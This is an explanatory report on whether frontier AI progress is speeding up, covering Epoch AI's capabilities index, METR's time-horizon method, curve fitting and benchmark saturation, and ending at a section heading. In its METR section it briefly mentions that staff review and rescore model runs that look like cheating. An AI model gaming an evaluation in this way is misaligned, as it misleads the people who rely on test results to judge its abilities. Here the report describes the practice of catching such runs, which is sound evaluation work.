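# Is AI progress speeding up or levelling off, and why do assessments of AI capabilities date so quickly?

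## What it means for AI capability to speed up, hold steady or level off

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the best AI systems gain abilities, such as writing software, proving theorems or managing a project. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about whether that pace is rising, constant or about to fall, partly because ability has no natural unit and partly because tests become too easy soon after people write them.

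In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. (An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision.) Two months later he tried some newer coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin tells this story in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, and adds that by then the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Part of Karpathy's October complaint still applied, though, as agents that ran a real café and a real shop that summer kept both open but lost money on them.

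Karpathy's reversal does not by itself show that progress sped up. His October remark was about what agents could do that month, and agents can cross a threshold of usefulness while improving at a steady rate. Wiblin gives a similar explanation, that more data and computing reduced the chance of a mistake at each step until handing over a well-specified job took less time than doing it. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%.

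Other judgements from 2025 were about the rate of progress. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on software tasks was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, and had come without any very large jumps. This has held up fairly well as a description of early 2025, but people now disagree about whether it also describes 2026.

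### Models, tests and training

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model holds that status only temporarily. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. Three years later, GPT-5.4 Nano, the small version of a newer OpenAI model, scored far above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. The index is kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

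A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It reaches saturation when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. A nearly saturated test can still produce an estimate, but a much less precise one. The nonprofit METR, for example, tests models on software tasks and reports a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). That range is too wide to tell from one model whether the trend has changed.

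Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a proof or a program with tests. A business strategy whose results take three years to appear provides very little feedback for training.

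Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models made the amount of computing used at answer time matter more. The same model may score higher when it has longer to think or more attempts, so a benchmark result reflects both the model and its computing budget. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at answer time and visible step-by-step working all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with what followed.

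### Four shapes a trend can take

Suppose an imaginary index of ability stands at 100 today and has been rising by 10 points a year. If it keeps rising at the same rate, it will stand at 110 in a year.

Now suppose that three months from now it stands at 105, twice the gain anyone expected. There are at least three ways to get there:

- A one-off jump. The index leaps 2.5 points at the start and then goes on at 10 a year. After a year it stands at 112.5, and it stays a quarter of a year ahead of the old line for good.
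- A steeper slope. The index now rises by 20 points a year. After a year it stands at 120, and its lead over the old line keeps growing.
- A rate that itself keeps rising. If the index follows 100 + 10*t* + 40*t*², with *t* in years, it also passes through 105 at three months, but after a year it stands at 150.

One surprising result is therefore compatible with 112.5, 120 and 150. Some curves of the last kind rise even faster. A hyperbolic curve, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), goes to infinity at the date *t*₀. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to past results, including a hyperbolic one.

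This confusion arose over Claude Mythos, a very large model that Anthropic previewed in spring 2026. On the company's own version of the ECI (AECI in the rest of this report), Mythos represented about six months of progress in two or three months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed four possible causes: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skills that would keep producing gains, and AI that had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two most plausible, and both imply a jump. By July Wiblin could add a successor model from two months later. Progress between the two models seemed to have returned to the old rate, so he too leaned towards a jump, but he warned that two points could not settle the question. In November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looked at a chart that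 also included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argued that a jump no longer explained the data once those models were added, and that the slope looked steeper by a factor of about 1.9.

Patterns can also combine. In Epoch AI's analysis, a jump together with a steeper slope best described the arrival of reasoning models, though several continuously steepening curves fitted almost as well on any single measure.

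### Axes and the S-curve

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so 10 to 20 takes up as much room as 80 to 90. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal multiples, so 10 to 20 takes up as much room as 40 to 80. A quantity that doubles every year curves upward on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. A straight line on a chart can therefore mean either a gain of a fixed number of points a year or a doubling every few months, so readers have to check which axis the chart uses.

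A logarithmic axis can also hide a change of pace. Todd used one to plot the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) and got what looked like a straight line, which would indicate steady exponential growth. But the growth rate was rising, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

Few things grow exponentially for ever. The usual alternative is the S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve,

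*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* the midpoint in time and *k* the initial growth rate. Long before the midpoint the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and what remains is *L* × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *m*)), a plain exponential. The gap between the two curves is easy to state: when the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it lies 5% below the exponential and is still growing at 95% of its original rate. No real set of test results is clean enough to show that. At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, and by then the bend is plain.

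Early data are therefore almost no help in estimating the ceiling, *L*. Two people can agree on every past measurement and still differ tenfold in their estimates of *L*. On a benchmark, *L* is known because nobody can score above 100%, so scores that flatten near the top reflect the test's upper limit and are weak evidence about the models' progress.

In an invented example, eight models released at equal intervals score 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 80 and 90% on a benchmark. The table shows the gain at each release on three axes. The third, the log-odds axis, plots the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns a logistic curve that tops out at 100% into a straight line.

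| Release | Score | Gain in points (linear axis) | Gain in doublings (log axis) | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | – | −3.89 | – |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | 1.00 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8% | 4 | 1.00 | −2.44 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 16% | 8 | 1.00 | −1.66 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 32% | 16 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 64% | 32 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 80% | 16 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 90% | 10 | 0.17 | 2.20 | 0.81 |

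On the linear axis, progress speeds up through the sixth release and then levels off. On the log axis, it holds steady for six releases and then nearly stops. That slowdown was inevitable because a score of 64% cannot double. On the log-odds axis, progress has not levelled off compared with the start. The last two gains are larger than the first three, with one unusually big step in between. Someone could argue that progress is speeding up because the step from 80% to 90% halved the failures and was larger on the log-odds axis than the step from 2% to 4%, or that it is levelling off because the last three gains were 32, 16 and 10 points. Both arguments are arithmetically correct. They differ on how much a point is worth at different heights on the scale, which cannot be determined from the scores.

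### Two claimed speed-ups and four positions

People often confuse two separate claims that AI progress has sped up. The first is that it sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. In data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models released before reasoning models and briefly alongside them. This evidence comes from models made by many companies. Epoch AI adds that the measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

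The later claimed speed-up starts in late 2025, and the evidence for it comes mainly from inside one company. After 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica also reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. The earlier pace in this comparison already includes a year of reasoning models,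 so one can accept the 2024 speed-up without accepting the later one.

Four broad positions have formed around these claims.

Some researchers believe that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this effect could compound, since better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cotra also argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

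Others see a fast but steady trend with one break, in 2024. Their main evidence is Epoch AI's straight line, and they think the shocks of 2026 are consistent with a steady rise of 14 points a year.

A third camp expects progress to slow as inputs run short. The argument, which Wiblin sets out without fully adopting, is that a company that automated its entire staff would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments, and that computing and labour may need to grow exponentially just to maintain the present pace because the remaining problems keep getting harder.

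Sceptics about measurement doubt that any existing scale can show whether AI capability is speeding up, holding steady or levelling off, because nobody has shown that equal steps in a score correspond to equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) gives an example in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*: going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

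### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

Frontier models are still improving fast on verifiable tasks but remain weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that models manage far shorter tasks in everyday research work than benchmark extrapolations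 predict.

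## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Several well-known benchmarks are already saturated. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test).

On a benchmark that is far too hard, by contrast, every model scores close to zero. Any single test therefore covers a limited range of ability, so nobody can use it to compare a 2023 model with a late 2026 one. Epoch AI launched the ECI in October 2025 to get around this limit. It developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind and drew on more than three dozen benchmarks.

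### How the ECI works

The index rests on one equation, which gives the score to expect when a particular model takes a particular benchmark:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

- *C* is the model's capability. A model has the same *C* on every benchmark.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals *D* scores 50%.
- *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes *D*.
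- σ is the logistic curve from the previous section, with its ceiling set at 1.

Exam boards and psychologists use the same equation, as part of item response theory, to compare people who sat different tests. Starting with only the scores, a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that reproduce all of them as closely as possible, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard.

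Rearranging the equation gives a model's capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty: *C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*. If *α* = 1, a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. A model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart. If *α* were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart, because on a steeper benchmark a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in score.

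Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale when some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose the model that scored 88% also takes a harder test with *α* = 1 and scores 27%. It is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the harder test must be 3 units more difficult than the easier one. If a newer model then scores 88% on the harder test, it is 5 units above the difficulty of the easier test and 6 units above the weakest model, although those two models have never taken the same test. Neither test alone would measure the gap between them well, because the equation predicts that the newer model would score 99.3% on the easier test and the weakest would score 1.8% on the harder one.

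The equation also implies that the same gain in capability raises the score less as a benchmark saturates. Near the middle of the benchmark's range, an extra unit of capability can raise the score from 38% to 62%. Going from 4 to 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 100 questions, that is about one more correct answer, a difference that one badly written question could hide.

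As a last step, Epoch AI rescales the raw units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Those anchors are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, so a rate such as 14 points a year is informative only when compared with another rate on the same scale. In theory, 10 points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but critics who call the 2024 trend break an artefact dispute this assumption. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

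### What can distort it

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Some results come from the companies that made the models, which can choose the flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Independent results don't solve the problem of developers training models to do well on popular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the best closed ones.

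All the scores are also calculated jointly, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. In the data that Epoch AI used for its analysis of the four years to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 had 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1. Neither gap was large compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but Gemini 3 Pro was no longer the highest-scoring model of 2025.

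In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind the index. It did so to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For example, the new method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

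Under any method of this kind, a score of 100% implies an infinite capability, since ln(1/0) has no finite value, so whoever fits the equation has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With *α* = 1, treating it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index. The objection will matter more as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

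The remedy is to keep adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July lists 13 additions to the benchmarks it tracks, after nine the month before, and seven of the 13 feed into the ECI. Around the same time, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, which gives a model up to several weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model scored 56%, which left plenty of room for higher scores.

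### The 2024 trend break

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the models that set a record on release, which left 17. It then fitted a line with one bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors.

The bent line fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of about 85%. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the two on standard measures that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line still did better. It also did better in 80% to 90% of repeated tests on resampled data, depending on the measure.

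With 17 data points, the size and date of the speed-up are less certain than the finding that progress sped up. The 90% interval for the size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. These dates are odd if reasoning models caused the speed-up, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the interval ended.

The mismatch probably arises because Epoch AI required the two segments of the fitted line to meet, so the line can't show a sudden jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the closest-fitting continuous line has to start bending before the jump. The trend lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026 give an estimate of how much earlier. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024,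 seven months before there were any reasoning models to measure, so a bend in April is compatible with a cause in September.

Those newer lines, reported in the previous section, have slopes of 14 and 6 points a year rather than 15.5 and 8.3. They describe the same break with different data. The newer analysis leaves out models from before 2023 and starts its slower line at GPT-4, which was strong enough to stay at the top of the index for about a year. Starting from such a high point makes the slower line look flatter. The faster rate is therefore a bit more than twice the slower one in the newer analysis, and a bit less than twice in the older one.

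### Eight curves and four measures

A bend in a single index could be a quirk of that index. In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four measures of capability and eight candidate curves.

Besides the ECI, the study used METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI used the same logistic equation to build a mathematics index from individual questions in several competition and research-level tests. It built another index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

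The curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, were these (*t* is time in years, and the other letters are numbers to be fitted):

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group, with a jump and a new slope allowed between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that change at a breakpoint | Constant, with at most one change |
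| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more gently |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises, how fast depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast later scores, because choosing the closest fit to existing points would favour the most flexible curves. The method is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and checked its predictions against later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main measure was the typical error over the following six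 months. The researchers fixed that horizon in advance as a compromise between real forecasting and the short history available.

They also varied the data. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the records into daily values, so that a company could not appear to speed up progress just by releasing models more often. One of these two did so by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

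On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separating reasoning models from the others gave the best forecasts across the three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. This result is slightly weaker evidence than the test suggests. Cross-validation fits each curve without the later scores, but the people choosing the curves could already see those scores, and by April 2026 it was well known in the field that reasoning models had been important.

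Epoch AI tested which of the smoothly steepening curves were close rivals by repeatedly removing a data point, or a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether the top-ranked curve changed. It kept as candidates the curves that beat the usual winner in at least 5% of these trials.

The rival curves are hard to rule out because they have almost the same shape over a few years. An index that gains 6 points a year for 18 months and then 14 points a year for another 18 months ends 30 points up. The quadratic 2*t* + 2.67*t*², with *t* in years, matches it at the start, at 18 months and at the end, and never differs from it by more than 1.5 points in between. The 90% interval on a single model such as Gemini 3 Pro extends about 2 points either way, so the curves would be hard to distinguish using real scores. If both continued for another two years, however, the first curve would be up 58 points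 and the quadratic 77.

The next few months of ECI data fit the straight line better. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the curve had kept steepening, the second rate should have been visibly higher.

### Where progress did not speed up, or may not have

WeirdML V2 was the exception in the April study. A single straight line fitted its data best, with no change when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It's also possible that there was a real break that didn't show up, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

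If the training explanation is right, the other three measures, which are mostly mathematics and programming, support narrower conclusions. WeirdML is itself a programming test that a computer can mark. Progress on an easily checked skill may therefore not speed up unless the conditions of the task also resemble those in training.

EBR-bench, launched in July 2026, gave a different reason for caution. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. Jobs require people to improve with practice, but a benchmark made of separate questions doesn't test for this. The result applies to the models of mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI intends to use the benchmark to notice when the ability appears.

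More recent evidence suggests that a high ECI does not translate directly into competence at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work in November. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A single score also doesn't show which subjects a model is good at. Soon after Astra came out, Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's overall score was 166 at the time. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 in that subject despite having a lower overall score.

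### One frontier, several companies

The frontier in these charts is the best score from any company, so it can speed up when only one of them does. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this happened in 2024. On this reading, OpenAI sped up when it introduced reasoning models and overtook everyone else, and for a while its trend was the frontier trend. Anthropic had no comparable speed-up that year. Its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible from the public ECI alone.

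The scores Epoch AI published in September support the part about OpenAI. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points. Five weeks later, o1-mini raised it by more than 7. OpenAI models set 10 of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026.

In the data up to summer 2026, nearly all of Anthropic's apparent speed-up came from one model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14.4 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That increase was modest, and far smaller than OpenAI's. The rate from Opus 4.5 was 23 points a year if measured to Fable 5 in June 2026, but 15 if measured to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

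nostalgebraist's point is about causes. If each company sped up once, by a similar factor, then the later break at Anthropic may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late, and would not need AI-assisted research to explain it. It would also mean that the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. The public scores fit this account, but they also fit others, since a list of model scores contains no information about how anyone produced the models.

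### The latest scores

The table compares recent record-holders with the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The last two scores come from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line at that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
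| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 | about +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 | about +6 |

The top five rows are close to the line partly because Epoch AI used those models to draw it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are a fairer test, and both are above the line. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of it.

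The trend's 90% prediction interval for a new record in the week of Fable 5.2's release ran from roughly 164 to 174, and the model's score was at the upper edge. If the old trend still held, about one record in twenty should be that high or higher. That is unusual but not extraordinary, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is "just one data point". Astra's score is less striking. It was 166 when Lee wrote about it, almost exactly on the trend line, and moved above the line only when it changed to 169.

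Two models may not be enough to show a new trend, because three months earlier the same chart gave reasonable grounds for thinking progress was slowing. No model in Epoch AI's data from mid-June to mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by 13 August the trend line had risen to 164.5 while the record was still 162.5. Gaps of this length used to mean very little. GPT-4 held the record for a year, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has come close, with o1 second at a little over three months. But from September 2024 to June 2026 a new record arrived every 53 days on average, so a summer without one now stands out.

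A separate index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a similar ranking at the very top. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) places Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Lower down, the indexes disagree. Artificial Analysis puts the original GPT-6 Astra at about 57, below Opus 5.5, whereas the ECI indicates that Astra is more likely to be the more capable of the two. The indexes include different tests, and neither order is wrong for the tests it is based on.

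On the ECI, the newest frontier models are further above the post-2024 trend line than the models before them. It should be clearer by May 2027 whether they represent a one-off jump or a faster rate of progress. If progress has returned to the old line by then, the record score will be about 175, barely higher than it is now. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump and the old rate of 14 points a year has resumed from the new level, the record will be about 181. If the rate has doubled, it will be about 188.

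## How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI ability by the time a skilled person would need for the same work, a more familiar unit than ECI points, which have no meaning outside that index. Its chart of models' time horizons against their release dates has become the best-known picture of AI progress. People also dispute the chart a great deal, partly because METR has few long tasks and has timed people on only a handful of those.

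### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each is a self-contained job with clear instructions, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR uses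 the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which gives a single slow worker less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. Software around the model gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. METR's staff review runs that look like cheating and rescore them where necessary. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

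The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.
- *β* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the equation behind the ECI, with one change. Epoch AI works out a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. That assumption allows METR to report ability in minutes and hours.

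The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so *β*(log *h* − log *t*) must equal log 4. Solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

### A worked example

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or about 720 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

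*β* = ln 4 / ln(720/70) = 1.386 / 2.331 ≈ 0.59

For a 30-hour task, the bracket in METR's equation is 0.59 × (ln 12 − ln 30), or about −0.54, which gives a success rate of 37%. A task two and a half times as long as the model's 12-hour horizon is therefore only moderately harder for it than a 12-hour task. For a 100-hour task the equation gives 22%, but nobody could check that prediction because METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

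The low slope also explains why the two horizons are so far apart. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. If horizons double every four months and the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon of frontier models will reach 12 hours about 13 months after their 50% horizon did.

Some of this gap comes from the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy ones, and each failure flattens the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these hypothetical results were better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

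Horizons at higher success rates are even more sensitive to a few failures. With Opus 4.6's slope, the 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### What the number means

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

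A model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and running it again on a task it failed often won't help.

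The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From seven months to about four

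When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

The seven-month figure is an average over a long period that ended only about six months after the first reasoning models appeared. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for more recent periods on both the old and new tasks. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

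| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not rerun models from before 2023, so the new figure for the whole period uses their old estimates.)

Growth since 2024 is faster than growth since 2023 on both the old and new tasks, so the speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models doesn't depend on the revision, though its size does. On the old tasks, GPT-5 scored 138 minutes and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 8.5 minutes, a 16-fold difference. On the new tasks, they scored 214 minutes and 3.6 minutes, a 59-fold difference. The two models were released 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time is about five months on the old tasks and three and a half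 on the new ones.

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It thinks the new collection is better but probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, and the measured growth rate depends partly on which ones it chose.

One outside analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated from the new data that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase that share quickly.

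In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Estimates for older models changed less, so the correction also made recent growth look slightly slower.

### Running out of long tasks

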